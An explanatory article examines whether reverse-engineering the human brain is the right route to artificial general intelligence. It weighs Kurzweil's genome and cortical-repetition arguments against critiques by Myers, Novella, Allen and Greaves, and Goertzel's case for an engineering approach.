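# Is understanding the human brain the right path to artificial general intelligence?

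## What does the claim say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can learn and do most of the intellectual work a person can. One long-standing proposal for building it is to find out how the human brain produces intelligence and then write programs that work on the same principles. Its supporters hold that this can be done without scanning a whole brain, copying one cell by cell, or waiting for vastly more powerful computers. The proposal is appealing because humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Whether it is the right path, meaning the fastest or most reliable one, depends on facts about brains, computers and the other ways of building AGI.

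### What AGI means

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for a person almost anywhere. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001. He suggested it as the title of a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which put more weight than Gubrud had on learning to solve problems that a system's makers had not prepared it for.

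Later definitions use different standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter, cited in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) took a well-educated adult as the standard and left out physical skills such as movement and touch. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects any human standard, arguing that human cognition is not really general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

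Whether understanding the brain is the right path to AGI can depend on how AGI is defined. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and both OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed two people who disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that the first large language models were already general, though not very capable. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from less reading. If Agüera y Arcas is right, large-scale training has already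 produced AGI. By Bach's standard, AGI has not yet been achieved, and the brain looks like a better guide to building it.

### Brains and trained networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive at nearly the same time, it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to the next cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths, which is a large part of how brains learn. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many synapses as neurons.

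The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and it is involved in perception, language and planning. A blog essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, describes it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, builds a predictive model from them, and uses the model to choose actions. This is a hypothesis, and if it is true, the neocortex would be easier to program.

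An artificial neural network is a program made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. To train the network, engineers give it examples and measure how wrong its answers are. A training program then uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. It moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction and repeats the process a vast number of times. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next word of a text, usually with further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Musser explains that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

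How a system learns is different from what it has learned. The rule for adjusting a neural network's weights fits in a few lines of code, while the finished weights can run to billions of numbers. Similarly, a newborn is able to learn French but doesn't know any yet. People who say the principles of intelligence are compact can only mean the learning procedure and the overall design, since nobody expects an adult's knowledge to fit on a page.

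### Three routes, and the separate matter of computing power

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out his reasoning. AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen doubted that any of them would work in time.

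The neuroscience route is to find out how the brain produces intelligence and then write software that works on the same principles. Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen did this on a very small scale with the housefly. After years of study they could write down the visual signal by which a fly steers sideways towards a moving target:

D(ψ) + r(ψ)ψ̇

Here ψ is the target's angle in the fly's field of view and ψ̇ is how fast that angle changes. D keeps the target centred, and r is close to constant. Anyone can program this, and finding it did not require a map of the fly's neurons. It is also narrow, because its constants suit chasing another fly a few inches away, so a fly will sometimes waste energy on a falling leaf. The neuroscience route to AGI would need the same kind of result for the neocortex, which is much harder to get.

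The emulation route, or whole-brain emulation, copies a brain without first working out how it produces intelligence. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. This still requires knowing how the brain's parts behave, as Allen objected, because a scan of a synapse doesn't show what the synapse does to the next cell. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for this route.

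The engineering route starts from computer science, mathematics, psychology or large-scale training, and does not follow the brain's mechanisms. Goertzel (2007) gave his own system, Novamente, as an example. Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world. A human teacher, controlling a second figure, played fetch with it and hid objects to test whether it remembered that they still existed. The hiding exercise was based on Jean Piaget's studies of children rather than on neuroscience. Large language models also mainly take this route, although neural networks began as a rough model of nerve cells.

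None of these routes requires a fixed amount of computing power. Engineering produced both Novamente, a project with three full-time staff, and current language models, which Bach criticizes for using vast amounts of computing power on even the simplest query. A program based on the brain could likewise need little computing power or a prohibitive amount.

Computing speed and training compute are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second, which limits how quickly it can run a finished program. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the program. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for four months performs about 10²² in total. Running a system can take little computation even when training it takes a great deal, so evidence that a computer matches the brain's speed doesn't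 show that training a mind on it is feasible.

### What it would mean to understand a brain

People often mean different things by "understand the brain" when they say that science will or will not do it. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision until his death in 1980, distinguished three levels of explanation. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* restates them for present-day researchers, most of whom accept the scheme. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

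Marr used a cash register as his example. The register computes addition because addition matches people's sense of how prices should combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not change the bill. Its procedure might be to add the rightmost digits first and carry, and its parts might be metal wheels or transistors. Someone could know every wheel in the machine without realizing that it adds, and anyone who understood addition could build a different adding machine without studying this one.

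A brain circuit can be much harder to explain than its function is to reproduce in code. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of some thirty neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Neuroscientists have its full wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still cannot completely explain how it works. A programmer can produce a steady rhythm with a single line of code. The paper argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, a person can find out what it does and why that is useful, then write ordinary code that does the same. On this view, human intelligence might be easier to work out than the nervous system of a hundred-neuron worm, because engineers know roughly what they want from human intelligence, whereas any quirk of the worm could be an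 accident or a response to an emergency that comes once in five generations.

A rhythm is an easy case, however. Marr had made a similar complaint about the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that perception picks out the constant features of a changing scene. Marr agreed, but asked how it does so. Recovering solid shapes from flat images proved very hard, and Gibson's account of the task, though correct, gave engineers no method for doing it. So the claim requires understanding the brain at Marr's algorithmic level, at least for the parts of intelligence that nobody can already program, but not the chemistry of every synapse. If a description of the task were enough, psychologists could supply it and engineers could do the rest, and there would be little reason to prefer the neuroscience route.

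*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* goes further, proposing synthetic brains with the same special-purpose computing machinery as real ones. It concedes that this would not be easy because present knowledge is incomplete.

### The claim as four premises

Set out so that evidence can count for or against it, the claim has four parts:

1. General intelligence rests on principles compact enough for people to state.
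2. Neuroscience can find those principles without a whole-brain scan.
3. Hardware that exists now, or nearly does, can run and train what the principles specify.
4. No route that ignores the brain arrives sooner.

Compactness is most plausible for the neocortex, if it really does run much the same procedure throughout. It is much less plausible for the brainstem and hypothalamus, older structures that house many instincts. An instinct may help in five hundred situations and harm in nearly as many, and survive because it helps on average, even though there is no simple description of what it computes. Anyone who defends the compactness premise therefore has to hold that general intelligence doesn't need most of these instincts, or that engineers can replace them with something simpler.

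Even compact principles might be hard to find. Allen expected a "complexity break", in which each advance in brain science reveals a level more complicated than the last. AI Impacts judged that he had not given enough support to settle the matter. The blogger guesses that a vague understanding of the neocortex could develop into AGI within a few decades, but acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries. They differ partly because many of those neuroscientists mean understanding the brain at the implementation level, and partly because they disagree about how fast the science can go.

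The premise about hardware applies to both training a program and running it. A program that could run on one server but needed a century of training on the world's largest computer would not satisfy it.

The last premise compares routes to AGI, so discoveries about the brain can't establish it alone. Few engineers ignore the brain entirely, and Hendrycks and colleagues based even their test of AGI on a theory of human abilities. The premise therefore has to mean that no route that ignores the brain's mechanisms will reach AGI first. It doesn't cover emulation, which relies on copying the brain, so anyone who calls the neuroscience route the fastest must also show that scanning and copying a brain would take longer.

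### Necessary, sufficient, fastest or merely helpful

Supporters of the claim draw conclusions of very different strength from it. They may mean that insight into the brain is necessary for building AGI, that it is sufficient given the available hardware, that it is the fastest route, or only that it helps. The premises about principles, neuroscience and hardware together support "sufficient". "Fastest" also needs the comparison with other routes. None of the listed premises supports "necessary", because AGI might still be built by a slower route without insight from the brain. A single AGI built that way would refute "necessary" but would not refute "helpful".

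Marr's work with Tomaso Poggio shows why the difference matters. Each eye receives a slightly different image, and the brain judges depth by matching points in one with points in the other. In 1976 Marr and Poggio published a procedure for this matching, which they had reached by studying human vision. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and that a second procedure, which they published in 1979, comes closer to what the brain does. Studying the brain had helped them, but their first procedure was not the brain's, and an engineer who wanted to measure distance with two cameras could have posed the same problem without thinking about brains. To show that brain insight was necessary, someone would have to show that every other approach fails, and a list of useful ideas from neuroscience cannot show that.

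Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, accepts part of the claim. He favors understanding the brain, but he also counts on better scanners and faster computers. Goertzel rejects the premise that no other route is quicker, and has argued since at least 2007 that waiting for neuroscience would take longer.

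## Why did Kurzweil think the brain's design could be understood?

Kurzweil was an engineer who worked on pattern recognition. One of his companies spent years training a computer to recognize continuous speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he noted that most AI researchers had paid little attention to how the brain works. He thought this was because they lacked the tools to observe a working brain closely enough to model it in detail. He expected better tools to reveal the "principles of operation" behind the full range of human thinking, and he expected those principles to supply the software for intelligent machines.

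Under Kurzweil's plan, neuroscientists would first measure how each type of neuron in a brain region behaves and how the region's parts connect. Modellers would then build a working simulation and test it against the real region. Once they understood the region's procedure, engineers would improve it, run it on circuits far faster than neurons, and combine it with existing AI methods. In the book's chapter of replies to critics, partly reproduced in Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil called this an "effective game plan" for getting human intelligence into a machine.

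Kurzweil thought that a brain region would be easier to describe than a single neuron, and he compared the brain to a computer. The equations for one real transistor are complicated. A circuit that multiplies two numbers uses hundreds of transistors, yet an engineer can model it with a few formulas, and a few pages can describe what a whole computer does. In Marr's terms, Kurzweil expected the brain's algorithms to be simpler than their implementation.

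His main example was a model of hearing by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts. Watts used studies of particular neuron types and their connections to write software with five parallel pathways that located and identified sounds in real time. In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, Kurzweil added that simulations of more than a dozen auditory regions had performed very similarly to the real regions in hearing tests. Kevin Shapiro, who researched higher mental functions and had reviewed the book for *Commentary* in December 2005, replied that such models had only confirmed that existing theories were plausible.

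Hearing is also very different from reasoning or judgment. Kurzweil himself considered emotional intelligence the brain's most complex ability. He linked it to about 80,000 spindle cells, which are large neurons with long fibres that connect to many other regions. He expected that researchers would struggle to work out exactly how these cells work until they had better models of those regions.

### Better scanners and faster computers

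Kurzweil's plan depended on much better scanners and computers, unlike the claim in its pure form. In 2005 the most widely used brain scanner, functional MRI, could distinguish points one to three millimetres apart, far too coarse to show single neurons. Kurzweil accepted that such scanners were inadequate for reverse engineering. But he wrote that the resolution of non-invasive scanners was doubling about every twelve months, and that in the 2020s billions of microscopic robots, or nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity from inside. By late 2026 nobody had scanned a brain this way.

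Kurzweil considered computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. He expected it to keep getting cheaper under his law of accelerating returns, the theory that each advance in information technology speeds up the next. But a machine with the brain's capacity would still need the right software to become intelligent, and he looked to the brain for that software.

Kurzweil saw building AGI as a separate project from uploading, his term for the whole-brain emulation of a particular person. He expected uploading by the end of the 2030s, but thought it would probably fail in practice unless people first understood the brain, because they would not know which details of the scan mattered. A theory of how the brain works would show, for example, whether a copy must record the position of certain molecules in a synapse or only their overall level.

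Kurzweil's dates follow from this order of events. He told *Commentary* that it was conservative to expect that we would understand the principles of human intelligence within 25 years. He predicted that by 2029 a simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He expected the Singularity, when people merge with far more powerful machine intelligence, in about 2045.

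### A million lines of code

Better tools would be little help if the brain's design were too large for people to grasp. Kurzweil answered this worry with a calculation from the genome, the complete set of a person's DNA. DNA is a chain of base pairs that come in four varieties, so each base pair can hold two bits of information. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the calculation from a press report of a talk that Kurzweil gave in August 2010:

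| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each | 6 billion bits |
| The same in bytes | about 800 million (750 million by exact division) |
| After compression | about 50 million bytes |
| The brain's share, about half | 25 million bytes |
| Converted to software | about 1 million lines of code |

The compression is lossless. It replaces repeated stretches with shorter instructions that still allow exact reconstruction. In 2005 Kurzweil had estimated the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, and remarked that this was smaller than Microsoft Word. The computational neuroscientist Terence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain.

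The last step, which converts bytes to lines of code at 25 bytes per line, is the least rigorous because it compares a compressed genome with uncompressed software. Ordinary program text compresses to perhaps a quarter of its size, so a fairer conversion would give about four million lines. This correction hardly weakens Kurzweil's argument, because his opponents had suggested trillions of lines, and software teams already maintain programs several times as large as four million lines. But a line count measures storage and doesn't show how long the code would take to write.

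A fully developed brain holds far more than 25 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated the total at about a billion billion bits, roughly a billion times the size of the compressed genome. He argued that the difference comes from repetition, chance and learning. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has a basic wiring pattern that the genome describes once and growth repeats billions of times. Many finer details are random, and an engineer can ignore them, just as one can explain a computer without recording every irregularity on the surface of its transistors. The brain acquires the rest of its information through experience.

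Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, reached a similar conclusion in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 10¹¹. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, so a complete list of their targets would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The uncompressed genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few to store the brain's wiring diagram, so it must instead contain rules for growing the wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

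### Myers: the genome is not a blueprint

P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, thought the calculation rested on a mistake. In his view the genome holds molecular tools and switches, and a brain arises only as billions of cells use them and respond to their neighbours and surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long, which he estimated would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. RHEB switches on one group of proteins that controls growth and suppresses another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence.

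Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He had meant the calculation only to set an upper limit on how complex that design could be. He also corrected press reports that he expected success in one decade, when he had said two.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers rejected the ceiling too. He argued that if a small seed starts a process that keeps gathering information, the seed's size doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor would not show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it.

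Information theory allows a more exact answer. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. One way to produce a brain's design would be to simulate its growth, so the shortest program for the design can be no longer than everything such a simulation needs:

K(brain design) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and surroundings) + K(laws of physics) + c

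Here c is the short program that combines the other ingredients. The inequality holds even if no computer could ever finish the simulation. Interactions between proteins add nothing to the right-hand side when they follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of physics, however hard they are to predict. Kurzweil was right about this. Myers's processor is a poor comparison, because programmers write the games separately and load them into it.

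Kurzweil said that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, objected in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, and depth perception from two eyes develops only if both eyes see. The motor system needs to work against gravity to develop, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella argued that these inputs shape the brain's design as well as adding memories to a finished brain.

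Kurzweil later answered that experience adds information to AI systems as well. This is partly right, since engineers can give a program text, images or a simulated body. But the brain's growth rules depend on certain inputs at certain ages, and a programmer who had only the rules would still have to find out what those inputs are and provide a substitute. Twenty-five million bytes is therefore a reasonable estimate for the inherited part of the design, but too low for the whole design.

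### The same parts, many times over

Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the brain's anatomy. In his reply to Myers, he described the cerebellum as a module of four types of neurons, repeated about ten billion times. He said the cortex has a more complicated module for recognizing patterns, repeated about a billion times, and that much of the wiring between modules is also repetitive. He told *Commentary* that the brain is a "probabilistic fractal", meaning that simple rules, applied repeatedly with some randomness, produce something that looks far more intricate than the rules themselves.

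Myers accepted the repetition but denied that the copies are interchangeable. The pyramidal neurons of the cortex are easy to recognize as a type, but each has its own branches and connections, and a brain made of identical ones would not work. Novella likewise thought that each repetition adds new and meaningful connections to the body and to other parts of the brain. He said Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to points in the field of view, but he expected this to be the easiest part of the cortex to explain. Nobody knew how a set of connections represents a word, along with its sound, spelling and meaning.

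These differences matter less if they come from learning, as a neural network's varied weights come from training. Kurzweil's argument requires only that the starting design and the learning procedure be repetitive, which could be true even if the finished brain is varied.

Shapiro pointed out in his reply that anatomists had described the cerebellum's repeating pattern more than a hundred years earlier. They lacked an account of its inputs and outputs, and so of what it contributes to thought. Kurzweil admitted that much of this remained unknown. Researchers already had the simple, repeated design in the cerebellum that he hoped to find elsewhere, but they had not learned from it what the cerebellum computes.

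### Is the neocortex uniform?

The argument from repetition matters most for the neocortex. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that the whole neocortex performs one basic operation. He had found that neurons in a narrow column through its layers respond to similar stimuli. The same layers and columns appear in areas for touch, sight and movement, so he suggested that an area's function depends mainly on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) Kurzweil relied on Mountcastle, reduced his count of modules from a billion to about 300 million, and made them the basis of his pattern recognition theory of mind.

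If Mountcastle was right, one piece of cortex should be able to take over another's work. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets. They removed some of the normal targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which passes sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals as the animals matured. Many of its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

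In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what rewired ferrets perceived. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and left the other side normal. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only to the normal side. When they showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light, so the auditory cortex was taking part in something like sight.

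The rewired cortex arranged its angle-detecting neurons less neatly than a normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. The experiments also swapped one sense for another, so it remains unclear whether the areas behind planning or language work in the same way. Anatomical differences between normal cortical areas are a further reason for doubt. The motor cortex barely has the layer that receives most incoming signals in sensory areas, and the primary visual cortex of primates has unusually densely packed neurons.

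Researchers have since compared brain areas by the genes their cells use. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti et al., 2023) sorted more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the brain into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. A brain with thousands of kinds of cell doesn't look like a few modules copied billions of times. However, much of the variety was among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, older structures beneath the neocortex.

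The neocortex itself turned out to be more regular. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad et al., 2023) compared eight areas and found the same 24 broad subclasses of cells in all of them. The proportions varied considerably, and the primary visual cortex had specialized inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells. These findings favour a common plan with local changes, a weaker version of Mountcastle's idea. They can't show whether the areas share a learning procedure, because two circuits might have the same types of cells but different procedures, or the reverse.

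### A short description can be hard to find

Even if Kurzweil was right about both the genome and the cortex, and the design of general intelligence would fit into 25 million bytes, people would still have to find it. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that size, and knowing that one of them contains the design doesn't help people choose among them.

Encryption is an extreme case of the same difficulty. A short program with a 32-byte key can generate billions of random-looking digits. The program and key together are tiny, but someone who has the digits and even the program cannot in practice recover the key. Brains should be easier to work out, because evolution does not favour hiding their method from scientists, who can also record from neurons, stimulate them and study the effects of injuries. How much easier depends on what those experiments reveal, which we can't predict from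 the size of the genome.

Kurzweil's account of neural network history includes a short idea that took decades to arrive. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their simplified model of neurons in 1943. Research on such networks suffered a setback in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could not solve certain easy problems. It revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, the weight-adjusting rule that engineers still use to train networks. In 2005 Kurzweil did not think backpropagation could explain how real brains learn, because they don't appear to have the necessary backward connections. Studying neurons more closely therefore might not have produced the rule any sooner.

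Zador's later work also supports both sides. Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small neural network to represent a genome. The small network calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons in a much larger network from their labels, so it could generate all of the larger network's wiring. The researchers trained it until the networks it generated did well before any training of their own. They compressed several standard network designs by several orders of magnitude, and the newly generated networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

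This is encouraging for Kurzweil because it shows that compact rules can specify a capable network. But the researchers found their rules by running an optimization program, not by understanding how the larger network worked. Evolution found the brain's rules through a much longer search. In his 2019 paper, Zador stressed that animals can do a great deal soon after birth, and concluded that much of their ability comes from evolution and relatively little from clever learning during life. If he is right, the 25 million bytes may consist more of many useful settings than of one elegant learning procedure, and settings are much harder to discover from first principles.

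### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted that the Singularity might happen one day but thought it was very far off. They argued that Kurzweil's dates required a massive acceleration in the understanding of every aspect of the brain, and that science seldom advances on schedule. Allen's "complexity brake" would slow progress further, because each deeper level of understanding requires more specialized knowledge. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the more closely researchers look at neurons, the more variation they find.

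They also doubted that detailed maps would be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives the example of someone who has a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy but still cannot simulate its flight, because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together.

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that they had cited only a 2001 essay of his and seemed not to have read the book whose title they parodied. The blog essay *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of his case. He said researchers would study types of neurons and the connections between functional modules, then use the methods they found to guide AI. He denied wanting to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He also said it was impossible for every neural circuit to be unique, because the design would then take hundreds of trillions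 of bytes, more than the genome can hold.

This last reply answers only a claim about the inherited design. Learning and chance can make every circuit in an adult brain unique even if all the circuits developed from a compact set of rules. Allen and Greaves could therefore be right about the variation that scientists see under the microscope even if Kurzweil is right that the rules are compact. Neuroscientists still have to work back from the varied circuits to the rules, and a complexity brake would slow that work.

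Kurzweil argued that individual technology projects are unpredictable, but the price of computing falls along a smooth curve. He compared this to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole very precisely. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers have a strong incentive to develop the next.

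The analogy works for computing because engineers can count operations per dollar. Nobody has a comparable unit for understanding a brain, and Kurzweil used the resolution of scanners and the size of databases as substitutes. Shapiro had already objected that twice as much data about the brain doesn't mean twice as good an understanding of it. Myers had also objected that an exponential forecast needs a starting value and a distance to cover, and Kurzweil gave neither.

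Allen and Greaves had no measure of the rate of progress either. AI Impacts lists the discoveries they offered as evidence that progress is irregular: the lasting strengthening of synapses through use, the brain's ability to reorganize itself, and the arrangement of the cortex in columns. Three surprising discoveries are too few to establish a rate, and cortical columns don't count against Kurzweil, because his argument from repetition depended on them.

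Novella argued that the benefit of faster tools depends on whether a problem gets harder as work progresses. The last tenth of the Human Genome Project was about as hard as the first, so faster machines sped up the work proportionally and it finished ahead of schedule. In other fields, each small improvement is much harder than the one before, which can cancel out exponential progress in the tools. His example was speech recognition, Kurzweil's own specialty, where accuracy had almost stopped improving.

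Within a few years, engineers had made speech recognition much more accurate by using larger neural networks and more data. In 2016 a team at Microsoft reported that its system transcribed recorded telephone calls about as well as professional transcribers. So Novella was too pessimistic about speech recognition. The progress lends some support to Kurzweil's faith in faster computers but little to his faith in neuroscience, because it did not come from a detailed new model of how people hear.

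### Large neural networks and the 2029 date

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and thought the world was on schedule. In the introduction, he credited new algorithms and large amounts of data with breakthroughs that came sooner than even experts had expected, and described large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as powerful and flexible. He saw the falling price of computing as the underlying cause. By then, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out.

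Kurzweil still compares AI with the brain. In his 2024 book, he presents deep neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of units, as a way to recreate the flexibility of the neocortex. He names memory for context, common sense and social interaction as the main abilities that language models still lacked. But these networks resemble the brain much more loosely than the working models of brain regions he had promised in 2005, and engineers built GPT-4 without those models.

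Kurzweil's 2029 date therefore no longer rests on the reason he first gave for it. In 2005 he expected the machine that passed the Turing test to be a functional simulation of human intelligence, so its success would confirm that scientists had understood the brain. A language model could pass the same test without confirming that. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that when they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges who chatted for five minutes with it and with a person took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's own standard is stricter. In 2002 he made a public bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and its rules give each judge two hours with every candidate.

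## Why did Goertzel choose not to wait for neuroscience?

Ben Goertzel started programming AI as a schoolboy around 1980, on a home computer with 16 kilobytes of memory. Programs that looked certain to work did nothing useful. He told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that this taught him that people don't solve problems the way they think they do, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to reproduce it. Kurzweil's answer was to look inside the brain. Goertzel, who later earned a doctorate in mathematics, agreed that this would work eventually, but he expected to find a quicker way.

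### The argument of 2007

Goertzel made his case in a talk for Terasem, an American organization interested in extending life through technology. Terasem published the talk in 2007. In it, he compared the neuroscience route with his own version of the engineering route, which drew on cognitive science for inspiration and used algorithms from computer science.

Goertzel guessed that learning from the brain would take until around 2040. He believed that neuroscientists did not understand higher-level cognition at all, and that this was the most important part. Anyone who wanted neuroscience to guide a design would have to wait, but a computer scientist could start at once. He thought a concerted, well-funded effort in computer science could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, though he did not explain why he chose that year and joked that it had a nice ring to it. His own system, Novamente,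 might do it in five years if it got enough money and everything went right.

He also conceded that if engineers map what the brain does and reproduce it in a machine, the result has to be intelligent. Even if the brain turned out to exploit quantum effects, they could build a quantum computer. Computer science offered no such guarantee, since people might not be clever enough and their designs might fail, but he preferred it because it could move fast.

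A small calculation shows why the gamble could still make sense. Goertzel gave no probability of success, so call it p. Suppose that computer science delivers AGI in 2020 with probability p, and that otherwise the world waits for neuroscience until 2040. The expected date is

2020p + 2040(1 − p) = 2040 − 20p

Even a one-in-four chance brings the expected date forward by five years. This holds only if neuroscience continues at the same pace, which was a fair assumption in 2007 because governments mostly fund brain research for medical reasons. The calculation also depends on Goertzel's two dates being right, and the 2020 date was the less well supported of the two.

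Peter Voss, who founded Adaptive A.I. to build AGI, took a similar view of Kurzweil. He argued that engineers should decide what problem they want to solve and solve it with the tools they have. Those tools were badly suited to reverse-engineering a brain, which could take many decades.

### Brain simulations and messy minds

In Dambrot's interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), Goertzel explains why he thought that two large brain simulations came nowhere close to a working piece of mind, even though they seemed to show neuroscience catching up. Henry Markram's Blue Brain project in Switzerland had simulated a single cortical column, and Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM had simulated a network about as large as a cat's cortex.

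Goertzel credited Markram with better equations for the flow of charge along a neuron. But Markram's simulated column matched a real one only statistically, and nobody knew how the column's signals carry information, so nobody could tell whether the simulation had preserved that information. Goertzel said that a simulation of his speech could likewise get the statistics of the sound right and lose everything he meant. Modha's network had random connections, because nobody knew the real wiring of a cat's brain.

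Goertzel was himself working in neuroscience, as a consultant on how the brain combines a bird's-eye view of a place with a first-person view, a task that involves the hippocampus and the parietal cortex. He regarded this work as separate from building a thinking machine because the neuroscience was still "too diverse, particular and unfinished".

Goertzel also had a hardware reason not to follow the brain closely. He told Dambrot that he would have liked a design that ran equally well on any machine, but that he kept having to move away from one for the sake of efficiency. A brain has billions of slow cells working at the same time, while a computer of 2011 had a few fast processors that fetched data from a separate memory. A method that is efficient in one may be wasteful in the other, so even with a correct account of a brain circuit, an engineer would still have to redesign much of it.

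In a 2010 essay on how the Singularity might arrive within ten years, Goertzel added that minds are necessarily messy collections of specialized parts. This conflicts with Kurzweil's view that the neocortex is made of one repeated module, and with the premise that general intelligence rests on compact principles. If Goertzel is right, a neuroscientist who discovered how the cortex learns would have explained only one part among many. But a messy mind is also harder to build through computer science, because engineers have to design each part and get them all to work together.

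### How his systems work

Goertzel took his list of parts from cognitive psychology. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, skills and events, and they have evidence that the mind handles these differently, such as different response times for recalling facts and performing skills. Goertzel gave each kind of memory its own methods in software and did not specify how the brain implements these kinds of memory.

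He has built four generations of systems on this plan. Webmind, in the late 1990s, ran many independent programs across the internet, but the computers and networks of the time were too weak for it. Novamente followed in 2001. In 2008 his team released much of its code as OpenCog, which volunteers then extended. The current system is a redesign called Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as drawing richly on cognitive science without trying to copy the human mind or brain in detail.

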